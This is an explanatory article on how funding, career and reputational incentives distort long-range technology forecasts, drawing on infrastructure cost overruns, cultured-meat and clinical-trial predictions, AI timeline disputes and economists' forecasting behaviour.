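# Incentive distortions in long-range technology predictions and how to correct for them

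## Why forecasters of distant technology are rarely held to their predictions

Long-range technology forecasts estimate when a technology that does not yet exist will arrive. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, counted a forecast as long-range if it looked ten or more years ahead. Governments use such forecasts to set research budgets, and companies use them to decide what to build. People have made them about artificial intelligence since at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing expected that by 2000 machines would pass his conversational test of intelligence about 30% of the time.

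People who forecast distant technology usually have something at stake besides being right. A founder who needs investors gains by predicting that a technology will arrive soon. A professor known for caution may gain by predicting a later date, and so may an official who would rather not regulate yet. An incentive distortion occurs when such rewards lead forecasters to say something different from what they believe, or influence what they try to find out. It is hard to establish how often this happens, partly because the predicted dates are difficult to pin down.

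### What a predicted date means

A milestone is a specified technological achievement whose date someone is trying to predict. A timeline is a forecast of that date, given either as a single date or as probabilities spread over many dates. The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. Resolution means settling the question by stated criteria once the outcome is known.

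The phrase "AGI by 2040" can mean several things. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though definitions differ a good deal. One speaker may mean that 2040 is the most likely year, and another that the chance of AGI reaches 50% in 2040. The head of a laboratory may mean that 2040 is a goal for his staff, even if he privately doubts that they will meet it. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes timelines from plans, which claim only that a certain course of action would succeed if somebody took it.

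A best guess can differ considerably from the median. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) gives the example of 1,000 drives to work. The most likely driving time is about 30 minutes, but a driver who allows 30 minutes arrives on time on only about 30% of mornings. The median is about 37 minutes, and being 90% sure of arriving on time requires 55. Occasional long delays stretch the distribution to the right. The distribution of arrival dates for a technology has the same shape, because the technology cannot arrive before today but can take a century. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026) also points out that the average date does not exist for anyone who puts some probability on AGI never arriving.

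Few people say what kind of estimate they are giving. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked software developers how long a programming task would take, then asked what they had meant by their answer. Thirty-seven percent meant the time the task would take if nothing went wrong, 27% the most likely time, 9% a cautious figure that they would very probably meet, and 5% a median. The other 22% did not know.

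Newspapers had trouble tracking the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that a forecasting group published in April 2025. Several later reported that the group had pushed back its dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) replied that the reporters had compared the year once considered most likely with a newer figure that was close to a median. The medians had also moved later, but from different starting points. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Eli Lifland's went from 2031 to the start of 2035. The same page reports that in 2018 Kokotajlo put a 30% chance on machines matching human intelligence by 2040, which Lifland now reads as a median of perhaps 2070. Someone who remembered only "by 2040" could therefore place Kokotajlo's median about three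 decades too early.

Forecasts are also hard to check when it is unclear what would count as the milestone. Muehlhauser collected examples from old forecasting exercises. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to resolve, because someone can look up the measurement. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder, because it is unclear whether a chess program would qualify, or a program that did well on IQ tests and nothing else. Even a careful forecast can be difficult to check. A 1967 forecast put the American population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000, but the researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed, one of which started counting at 15. Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether a failed forecast was made with confidence or as a long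 shot.

### Three ways for a date to be wrong

When a technology fails to appear by its predicted date, the forecaster may have shaded the date for gain, which is the incentive distortion, or may equally have believed the prediction. Psychologists call the second kind of error the "planning fallacy" when people underestimate how long a task will take despite knowing that most similar tasks ran late. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a study of psychology students who predicted when they would finish their honours theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% of them overran. They had been asked for realistic predictions and had no grant or contract to gain by predicting an early finish.

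The planning fallacy is less widespread than its fame suggests. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed the research on time predictions and found about as much overestimation as underestimation. They did find the expected optimism in software projects of at least 100 work hours, which had a median overrun of about 20%. The fallacy also concerns people's predictions about their own tasks, and many who forecast a distant technology are not building it.

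Rewards can also affect what forecasters honestly believe. In one experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, researchers offered some participants money for being among the fastest at folding paper figures. Those participants predicted shorter times than an unpaid group but took about as long. They were probably not lying; wanting to be quick seems to have affected what they expected. In another experiment, researchers offered participants $2 for a prediction within a minute of the true time and $4 for one within 30 seconds. These participants predicted times that were too long, and their predictions were less accurate than the control group's. Restaurant waiters, who face angry customers when a table is late, exaggerate the wait. The direction of the bias depends on which mistake has worse consequences for the forecaster.

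The remaining source of error is the selection effect, a skew caused by who makes forecasts or which ones get recorded. It can occur even when no forecaster is dishonest or biased. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen imagine ten house painters whose time estimates are right on average, some too high and some too low. A customer who hires the cheapest will tend to get one whose estimate was too low, and will conclude that painters are optimistic.

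Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, estimated how large a forecast error selection alone can produce. They took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan, treated the recorded costs and benefits as the true values, and added random errors to simulate unbiased forecasts. Then they picked the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefit to cost. When the random errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than forecast, and their forecast benefits were about 15% too high. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures were around 30%. Studies of real transport projects report average cost overruns of between 0 and 50%, so selection alone could produce most of the observed overruns. Eliasson and Fosgerau were responding to Flyvbjerg, who had inferred deception from the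 overruns. They rejected his inference but granted that his conclusion might still be true.

Selection can also skew technology timelines. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, write about it and volunteer a date. Lifland recalls that in 2021, when his own median was 2060, he applied a rule of thumb that people in AI and AI safety are "biased toward / selected for short timelines". Selection could also skew timelines toward later dates, for instance in a survey that reached only researchers who had spent their careers on problems that remained unsolved.

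### How little a distant reward weighs

Forecasters' wish to be right often limits these errors over a few months, but it has little effect over decades because forecasters get little feedback. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range forecasting studies, or with their funders, ever went back to see how the forecasts had turned out. In many cases the organisers had no concrete plan to do so. Some who did intend to check chose a scoring formula that did not reliably reward forecasters for stating the probabilities they actually believed.

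The long wait before a prediction falls due also makes it hard to hold the forecaster to it. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) note that people unconsciously edit their recollections until they remember having been right. People also change jobs, and a forecaster who makes a 25-year prediction at 50 will be 75, if still alive, when it falls due. Public works have a similar mismatch over a shorter period. A politician's term is typically four years, while Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the usual time from first planning to opening day for a large project at 10 to 15 years. They add that when many people share responsibility for a failure, it is hard to blame any one of them.

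One number can summarise all this. The accountability weight, *w*, is the share of a future reward for accuracy that still counts with the forecaster today. If *q* is the chance each year that checking lapses for good, and *r* is the yearly rate at which the forecaster discounts future rewards, then after *t* years

*w* = ((1 − *q*) / (1 + *r*))^*t*

Suppose *q* is 10% and *r* is 5%. Each year then multiplies the weight *w* by 0.9/1.05, or about 0.857, so *w* is about 0.46 after 5 years, 0.21 after 10 and 0.02 after 25. A $1,000 prize for accuracy is worth about $463 to the forecaster today if it is due in 5 years and about $21 if it is due in 25, which is less than a favour worth $50 today.

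Most of the loss in this example comes from the chance that checking lapses. Without discounting, the weight after 25 years would be only 0.07. If a durable institution cut the yearly chance of a lapse to 1% and discounting stayed at 5%, the weight would be 0.23, about eleven times as high as in the original example.

When *w* is low, the direction of any bias in a forecast depends on the forecaster's other rewards. If there are none, the likely result is carelessness. The formula also omits some things that restrain people, such as pride in honest work or immediate ridicule from a colleague for a silly number.

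### When experts can be expected to judge well

Late checking also does harm because forecasters who never learn how they did cannot improve. The psychologist Shanteau argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that research on expert judgement had focused too much on the person and too little on the task. Armstrong and Sotala drew on that work for a list of task conditions, given here in slightly plainer words.

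| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when |
|---|---|
| they get feedback | they get none |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is hard to predict |
| the thing they judge stays the same | it keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| experts agree on what they are looking at | experts disagree about it |
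| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem breaks into parts | it does not |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Armstrong and Sotala give feedback the most weight among the conditions for good expert performance, and write that performance "drops precipitously" when feedback is late or missing. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also say that experts need immediate, accurate feedback and a task regular enough for them to learn from it. Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive do poorly on nearly all the conditions. Armstrong and Sotala found only one clearly favourable condition, that everyone expects some errors, and judged that most AI experts would get no feedback on their dates at all.

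That last judgement is now somewhat too strong. Forecasters can break the problem up and predict nearer events, as Armstrong and Sotala themselves recommended, and fast progress has produced many such events. In July 2022 Lifland moved his median from 2060 to about 2050 after badly underestimating how quickly AI systems would improve on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The test results gave him real feedback, though only on his predictions of test scores and not on when AGI would arrive.

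Flyvbjerg and colleagues sort forecasts by how well forecasters can learn from their results and whether they have an incentive to be honest. Weather forecasters have no reason to lie and learn the answer quickly, so their errors are small. Computer-game companies have plenty of practice but still announce release dates they do not keep, to pre-empt sales of rival products. Entrepreneurs who own their firms gain nothing by fooling themselves, yet a third of them regard success as certain in a field where more than 80% fail. Forecasters of one-off concert halls and stadiums have both poor feedback and bad incentives. Forecasters of distant technology also get poor feedback, almost by definition, but their incentives vary.

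### What would count as evidence

An honest expert who gets no feedback can be badly wrong, so neither a motive nor an error is enough to show that incentives distorted a forecast. Showing this requires either comparing forecasters with different stakes who answered the same question, or comparing forecasts with outcomes.

Rail and road projects allow a rough comparison between forecasters with different stakes in their forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain that rail schemes typically compete for discretionary grants, so promoters gain by making their schemes look good, whereas highway agencies usually receive road money as a block and divide it up. Rail planners underestimated costs by about twice as much as road planners. They also overestimated passenger numbers by around 100% on average, a bias that did not appear for roads. In a study of 234 traffic forecasts, "deliberately slanted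 forecasts" were given as a main cause of error for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects.

This is suggestive, and the admissions of slanting are hard to dismiss. But the comparison has two weaknesses. Road projects are more common, so road planners get more practice, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge. Eliasson and Fosgerau also proved that the apparent bias grows as the threshold for approval rises, so fiercer competition for grants would enlarge the selection effect even among honest planners. A cleaner test would put an identically worded question, with the same deadline, to people who differ only in what they stand to gain.

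Outcomes show the size and direction of a forecast's error, but an investigator also needs the forecasts that nobody acted on or published to tell whether forecasters slanted their predictions or the error came from which predictions were selected. Long-range forecasts are also harder to judge because predictions of early dates can be checked first. If one person in 1990 predicted a machine for 2010 and another predicted the same machine for 2090, only the first can have missed a deadline by now. A tally of missed deadlines would therefore make forecasters as a group look too optimistic, regardless of whether the second prediction proves right.

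## How the need for funding shapes predicted dates

Teams working on a distant technology usually need outside funding for years before they have anything to sell. The investors, grant agencies and governments that provide it want to know when the technology will be ready, but most cannot check the answer. The team knows much more about the remaining work than they do, and some answers are more likely than others to bring in funding.

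### How a near date wins money

Predicting an early date attracts money partly because funders discount future gains. Suppose a technology will be worth $100 million when it arrives, and a funder discounts future gains by 10% a year. To that funder, the technology is worth about $15 million today if it will arrive in 20 years, and about $39 million if it will arrive in 10. A team that cuts its prediction from 20 years to 10 makes its project look 2.6 times as valuable without changing the work.

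A team that honestly expects to need 20 years looks like a bad investment next to a rival that promises an earlier date, so it has to match that date or find another way to impress funders. Flyvbjerg has complained that in public works, many projects that probably should go ahead lose out to others "with better misrepresentation". Funders may learn to assume that every project will take longer than promised, but that hurts the honest team most, because its date needed no correction.

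The penalty for missing the date comes later. Let *G* be what the funding is worth to the team, *p* the amount by which a nearer date raises the chance of getting it, *m* the added chance of missing the date, and *L* the loss that a miss would bring. With *w* as the accountability weight, exaggerating pays when

*p* × *G* > *w* × *m* × *L*

Suppose a near date raises a team's chance of winning $1 million in funding by 20 percentage points, an expected gain of $200,000. The team would have met an honest date but is sure to miss the near one, and will then lose $500,000 in reputation and future contracts. If the near date is 10 years off, *w* is 0.21 on the assumptions used earlier, and the loss counts for about $107,000 today. If it is 5 years off, *w* is 0.46 and the loss counts for about $231,000, which is more than the gain. These numbers are invented, but the temptation is probably greatest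 for dates near enough to interest a funder and far enough away that a miss carries little weight.

Other people may also bear much of the loss. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) describes how Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel, raised money from the public in 1987. Its prospectus called 10% a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Two hundred banks passed the figures on to investors, many of them small savers, and the tunnel cost twice the forecast. The prospectus had presented a best-case cost as the expected cost.

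### Who gains from a distant date

A company that wants to delay regulation can tell legislators that the dangerous version of its product is decades away, yet the same company may have reason to give investors an early date. An established manufacturer gains if customers believe that a competing technology is a long way from ready, because they will keep buying the old one. Researchers with an unfashionable approach may win grants by persuading funders that the fashionable one has stalled.

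Public works offer an example of padding, though in costs rather than dates. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) cites research on Italian projects whose contracting authorities tended to overestimate the money they would need. Eliasson suggests that they may have feared overruns and added too large a reserve. Officials have a reason to request too much money if they will have to answer for overspending.

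### Evidence from fields with known outcomes

Companies that grow meat from animal cells have relied on investors since long before they had a product. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021), by Neil Dullaghan of the research group Rethink Priorities, collects 273 public predictions, many of them from these companies. By January 2022, 90 predictions about when cultured meat would be on the market had come due. Ten had come true, and the other 80 had all been too early.

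Even the successful predictions counted as correct only under a generous standard. Several had said only that a product was "at least" two or three years away. The product that fulfilled the successful predictions was a chicken nugget, about 70% cultured meat, which a private club in Singapore began selling in December 2020 at a loss to the maker. None of the predictions in the collection that were for more than seven years ahead had been right.

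The one-sidedness is partly due to timing, since predictions of late dates could not yet have failed, and Dullaghan did not search systematically. The futurist Anders Sandberg also suggested that people who think a technology is impossible or very remote tend not to offer dates. Still, 80 of the 90 predictions failed, which is a poor record for the people who did offer dates.

It is harder to say whether money caused it. Some readers of the findings pointed out that optimism helps companies attract funding, staff and press coverage. Others suspected wishful thinking, because many people in the field regard factory farming as a moral catastrophe and badly want an alternative. A former cultured-meat scientist blamed technical problems that were much harder than most people knew "or would care to admit".

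The best available comparison is with Metaculus, a public forecasting site whose users mostly were not selling cultured meat. In 2021 their forecasts implied that products with at least 20% cultured meat would sell for $3 per 100 grams or less between 2022 and 2027. Most of the unresolved predictions in Dullaghan's collection that cultured meat would match ordinary meat on price gave years between 2024 and 2031. The questions differ too much for a proper test, but the Metaculus users do not look clearly more cautious. The collection therefore shows that people who needed funding were severely optimistic, but not that the need for funding caused their optimism.

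Research on public works comes closer to showing motive. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the final costs of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion, with the estimates made at the time of the decision to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects, and the average overrun was 28%. Rail projects overran by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34% and roads by 20%. The overruns had not shrunk over 70 years.

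Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued from this pattern that promoters were lying. They reasoned that honest errors would fall on both sides of the true cost, and that a profession that was merely too hopeful would have learned from decades of overruns. They also cited interviews in which American transit planners, engineers and economists told the planning scholar Martin Wachs that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts for a local elected official. Other forecasters said they kept estimates low to save public money, because they believed contractors would spend whatever the budget allowed.

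Neither of the statistical arguments is secure. Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that honest errors do not cancel out once officials have picked the projects that look cheapest. And when results take a decade to arrive, planners may never learn to correct honest optimism. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the 2002 study's method and conclusions more broadly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call lying the best explanation in their summary, but in the article they disclaim "final proof" that it is the main cause.

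Eliasson has since followed 292 Swedish transport investments through successive national plans. Estimated costs rose by 28% on average as projects moved from early to late planning, but only by about 7% between the final go-ahead and completion. Most projects' costs changed little, but a minority became far more expensive. The government hardly ever dropped a project once it had entered the plan, even if its cost rose sharply, so a project could win funding with a low early estimate and keep it when a later, more accurate estimate was higher. Eliasson thinks this gives a project's beneficiaries a reason to underestimate costs. He accepts that political bias exists, but says nobody knows how much of the overruns it explains.

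Wachs's interviews remain the most direct evidence that pressure to win funding changed some forecasts, because the people who changed the forecasts said so. The sample was small, however, and Wachs conceded that most of his evidence was circumstantial. The interviews do not show how common the practice is, and they concern costs and passenger numbers more than dates.

Medical researchers have made badly optimistic forecasts of dates even when no money depended on the answer. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials how likely their trials were to succeed on their main measure, recruit all their patients and finish by their registered dates. They received forecasts from 740 investigators and then waited for the outcomes.

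| Event | Trials with known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant benefit on the main measure | 104 | 60% | 43% |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% |
| Completion by the registered date | 536 | 72% | 13% |

The investigators' predictions were much less accurate about timing than about whether the treatment would work. They were answering an academic survey that paid nothing for accuracy and could not award them a grant, so ordinary optimism alone seems able to produce very large errors about dates.

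Funding may still have had an indirect effect. Each investigator was judging a completion date already on the public register. They may have chosen that date with a sponsor in mind and been reluctant to disown it a few months later. Benjamin and colleagues note that some investigators may have expressed confidence despite private doubts. They also cite a study of neurology trials in which researchers taking part in a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts, who had no stake in it. But that comparison concerned the treatment's effect, not the trial's finishing date.

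### Predicting from the record of similar projects

Reference-class forecasting is a correction that does not require anyone to decide whether a promoter is lying or merely hopeful. A forecaster sets aside the details of the project and asks how similar projects turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who outlined the method in 1979, called this perspective the "outside view".

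The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects that resemble the new one, finds the spread of their results, and places the new project within that spread. Suppose ten earlier tunnels overran their budgets by 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 and 150%. Five of the ten overran by 20% or less, so a government that accepts a 50% chance of staying within budget adds 20% to the promoter's estimate. Eight overran by 60% or less, so a government that wants an 80% chance adds 60%. The same method works for completion times.

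The trial forecasts suggest how much a simple base rate can improve on expert opinion. Benjamin and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The investigators scored 0.52 when predicting whether trials would finish by the registered date. A rule that gave every trial a 27% chance, the rate among several thousand other registered trials, scored 0.14. The rule had some benefit of hindsight because that rate came from trials registered in the same years, but the gap is very large.

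Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes the method's first practical use, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The British government had made such adjustments compulsory for large projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found an average overrun of 5% among 39 large British transport projects approved after the change, against 38% in an earlier Treasury review of 50 public projects. The budgets for the 39 projects were supposed to give an even chance of avoiding an overrun, and 62% of the projects avoided one. In the United States, where planners did not use the method, budgets were supposed to give a 70% chance, but 53% of 68 projects avoided an overrun.

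The average improved impressively, but the British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. A larger budget also makes an overrun less likely, even if forecasting hasn't improved. Park counted only cost increases after full design, whereas most of the cost growth in Eliasson's Swedish data came earlier. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues review 61 articles and describe several other comparisons that favour the method. They also describe one from Iceland that found little reason to adopt it because existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.

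Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether the method works against deliberate distortion. Flyvbjerg expected it to help little where political and economic pressure was the main cause of error. Kahneman told Park that it should help there too if an independent agency does the checking, because the forecast comes from past results and not from the promoter. Park reads the British figures as support for Kahneman. The figures are compatible with his view, but confirming it would require some way to tell which of the earlier overruns came from deliberate distortion.

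Promoters who know that an official will add 40% to their estimate may cut it further beforehand. Eliasson adds that a uniform increase leaves the ranking of projects unchanged, so the most underestimated project still wins. For distant technologies, the reference class is also hard to choose. Finished projects are easy to find, but inventions that never arrived leave few records, and leaving them out makes the predicted dates for new inventions too early. Someone with a stake in the answer can also argue for whichever class gives the date they want.

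### The dispute over AI timelines

In 2019 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that predictions of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) attract money and attention, which pushes people to state earlier dates. As a sign of how far the effect had spread, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. She called the result a scam, but said it did not depend on conscious lying. She also thought colleagues' criticisms of Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the dominant approach to AI, tended to make short timelines look more credible than they were.

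The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but argued that their bias did not make their conclusion false. Most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked in nonprofits, and many of those Taylor criticised were professors, so he thought commercial motives did not explain their views. He also objected that she had listed only pressures towards early dates. A critic could write an equally persuasive essay about pressures towards late dates, he said, and evidence that is equally easy to find whichever side is right should not change anyone's mind.

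Others questioned how much protection nonprofit status gives. Think tanks and universities sell guidance, and demand for it rises when a technology seems both powerful and imminent. But researchers also had a financial reason to predict late dates. Disappointed funders had withdrawn from AI during its "winters", and researchers who remembered those periods feared that another wave of hype would end the same way. A late date sounded scientifically respectable to them and helped protect the field's funding. Some people who expected AGI soon might also keep their reasons private for fear of showing others how to build it, which would make the public arguments for early dates look weaker than the private ones.

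Taylor replied that a court lets a lawyer argue one side without requiring the same lawyer to argue the other. She did not believe she could have written an equally strong essay about bias towards late dates, but she accepted that there was pressure to hold mainstream opinions, which at the time included fairly long timelines.

Taylor identified a plausible pressure, but neither she nor her critics measured which pressure was stronger. Alexander proposed asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable voicing. This would at least show which way researchers felt pushed, though they might hide their discomfort too. Six years later, one participant who had been wary of the hype wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right about the direction.

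### What AI company leaders predicted

AI companies now raise money on a scale that makes Taylor's worry more pressing. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reported the dates alongside a plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* noted that he gave them on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that opened new ways to raise capital. The timing establishes a motive for naming early dates, but it doesn't show whether the dates were honest.

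OpenAI reached the first goal on schedule. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had met its definition of the intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research, and that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. However, the date was partly a plan, because OpenAI chose the definition and could direct its own staff and computers towards meeting it, which an outside forecaster could not do.

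Other dates have fared worse. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions. By August 2026, it had settled five and marked four of those as missed. Heads of AI companies made three of the four missed predictions.

| Who | Prediction | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
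| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Automated AI research intern by September 2026 | Met |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | True automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Not yet due |

In a tally of hits and misses, a prediction that comes true three months late counts the same as one that comes true thirty years late. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei's prediction was too early but not far-fetched. The website also picks the "loudest" predictions, which may well be bolder than average.

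Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at how far off forecasters were over 18 months of progress. Company leaders' predictions were somewhat too early. AI experts' were too late, and those of the general public and superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, were later still. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. Consistent with Taylor's argument, the people with the most money at stake erred towards early dates, but anyone who dismissed them and relied on the superforecasters would have done worse.

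Todd suggests that when the leaders said something would happen in six months, a reader would have done well to expect it in six to 18. This is a rough form of reference-class forecasting, with the leaders' own record as the class. Altman announced his second goal, an automated AI researcher, 29 months ahead, and multiplying that time by the same one to three would put its arrival between March 2028 and January 2033. However, the multiplier comes from forecasts that fell due within 18 months, and the cultured-meat companies' record was worst at the longest horizons.

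## How careers and reputations push forecasts together or apart

Forecasters can have a career stake in their predictions even when they have no investors to please. Bank economists, stock analysts and academic researchers win jobs and invitations partly through their predictions, often years before anyone can tell whether they were right. Economists have studied how this affects forecasts of growth, interest rates and company profits, most of which can be checked within about a year. They found that concern for reputation can pull forecasts together, which they call herding, or push them apart.

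### Looking well informed and winning a contest

*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) compares a forecaster who wants clients and employers to believe she is well informed with one in a contest where only the most accurate forecast wins anything.

Suppose everyone in a field expects a milestone in 2050, but one forecaster has private evidence, such as unpublished results, that points to 2030. She gives her evidence and the shared expectation equal weight, so her honest forecast is 2040.

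A forecaster who wants to look well informed has to consider what people will infer from her forecast. They cannot see her evidence, but they can work it out if they assume she is honest. If she forecasts 2040, which is halfway between the consensus of 2050 and 2030, they will infer that her evidence pointed to 2030. Later they will judge her by how close that evidence came to the truth. She expects the milestone around 2040, so she wants them to think her evidence pointed to 2040. She therefore forecasts 2045, halfway between 2050 and 2040, which is five years closer to the consensus than her real estimate.

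An alert audience will allow for the shading and take 2045 to mean that her evidence pointed to 2030. She will then have to say mid-2047 to give the impression she wants. Each further allowance halves the distance between her stated date and 2050, until people can learn nothing from her exact number. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that when the audience correctly anticipates forecasters' behaviour, forecasts become imprecise instead of shaded. She can still say "before 2050" and be believed, since she expects the milestone before then, but nobody can learn from her whether the evidence pointed to 2030 or 2045.

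A contest gives her the opposite incentive. Suppose everyone who names the right five-year period shares the prize equally. She gives a 20% chance to the period around 2040 and 15% to the period around 2035. Three rivals with less striking evidence have already picked the 2040 period, and nobody has picked the earlier one. Joining them would give her an expected 5% of the prize, while picking the 2035 period would give her 15%. She therefore exaggerates her private view, by an amount that depends on what her rivals have picked. When everyone reasons this way, the forecasts end up too far apart. Forecasting tournaments that pay only the winner create the same problem, even if their scoring formula is sound.

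Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputational part of the theory in a laboratory. Some participants made reports, and others compared each report with the outcome and judged how well informed the reporter was. In line with the theory, reporters told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain. When the shared expectation is weak, reporting evidence against it is less likely to make someone look badly informed. Some of the participants' behaviour did not fit the theory.

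### Economists who sell their own names

Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, asked why economists publish forecasts that differ from the average of their colleagues' forecasts, when that average is public and nearly always more accurate. They supposed that employers pay a forecaster for accuracy and also for publicity, which goes to whoever gets the right answer. A forecaster who predicts the value *x* can then expect to earn

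base pay − *s*(*µ* − *x*)² + *bP* × *f*(*x*) / *n*(*x*)

Here *µ* is the average expected outcome, *f*(*x*) is the chance that the outcome will be *x*, and *n*(*x*) is the number of forecasters predicting *x*. *P* is the value of the publicity, and *s* and *b* are the weights the employer puts on accuracy and publicity.

Forecasters with identical beliefs all predict the mean, *µ*, if they are rewarded only for accuracy. If they are rewarded only for publicity, they move away from crowded predictions until every prediction offers the same expected reward, and the spread of forecasts then matches the probabilities. For example, if 100 forecasters seeking only publicity agree that growth has a 10% chance of being 1%, ten of them will predict 1%, and the group will appear to disagree. In the same way, a wide spread of published dates for a technology might come from uncertainty that all the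 forecasters share.

Laster and colleagues tested the idea on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth for the coming year. The forecasts came from 129 firms and appeared over 20 years in the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators, whose publisher holds an annual dinner to honour the most accurate forecaster. They expected manufacturers' economists to stay near the average because manufacturers use forecasts mainly for planning, and independent consultants to stray furthest because they gain most from publicity.

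The results matched the prediction, with independents' forecasts differing from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for banks and 0.37 for industrial corporations. The independents also made the largest errors. Over the whole period, the average forecast was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms that had taken part most regularly, so a firm that cared only about accuracy could have copied it.

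The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the average, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. The need for publicity seems to have made forecasts more extreme in both directions, with little effect on the average.

Sincere overconfidence could also scatter forecasts. Laster and colleagues cite a study of Treasury bill rate forecasts by Ehrbeck and Waldmann, who blamed overconfidence for what they found. When a forecaster went 0.10 points above the previous month's average, the error typically grew by 0.056 to 0.079 points, so most of the departure was a mistake. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* also reports that individuals revise their forecasts too much, including people who do not call themselves professional forecasters and presumably have less of a professional reputation to promote. Overconfidence does not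 easily explain why consultants stray further than manufacturers, unless overconfident economists are more likely to become consultants.

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, followed economists through their careers. The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996) describes his sample of 118 economists and 15 computer models, taken from Business Week's year-end forecasts for 1971 to 1992. For every ten years of experience, economists' growth forecasts moved a further 0.22 percentage points from the average and became less accurate. That is a noticeable change, since growth was often only 2 or 3%.

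The scatter of forecasts increased sharply among 11 people who founded firms named after themselves during the period, but changed little among economists who stayed with one employer. A lasting difference in temperament cannot fully explain the increase, since it occurred within the same people. But there were only 11 founders, and they may have started their firms because their views had become unusual.

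Lamont's finding about experience has not held up well. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated his test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and found the opposite. The paper links this to a difference in method between the surveys. That difference may be anonymity, since Business Week printed its forecasters' names and the Philadelphia survey keeps them confidential. However, The Wall Street Journal also prints names, and Mitchell and Pearce's *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (2004) did not find that economists became more extreme with age in its forecasts from 1982 to 2002.

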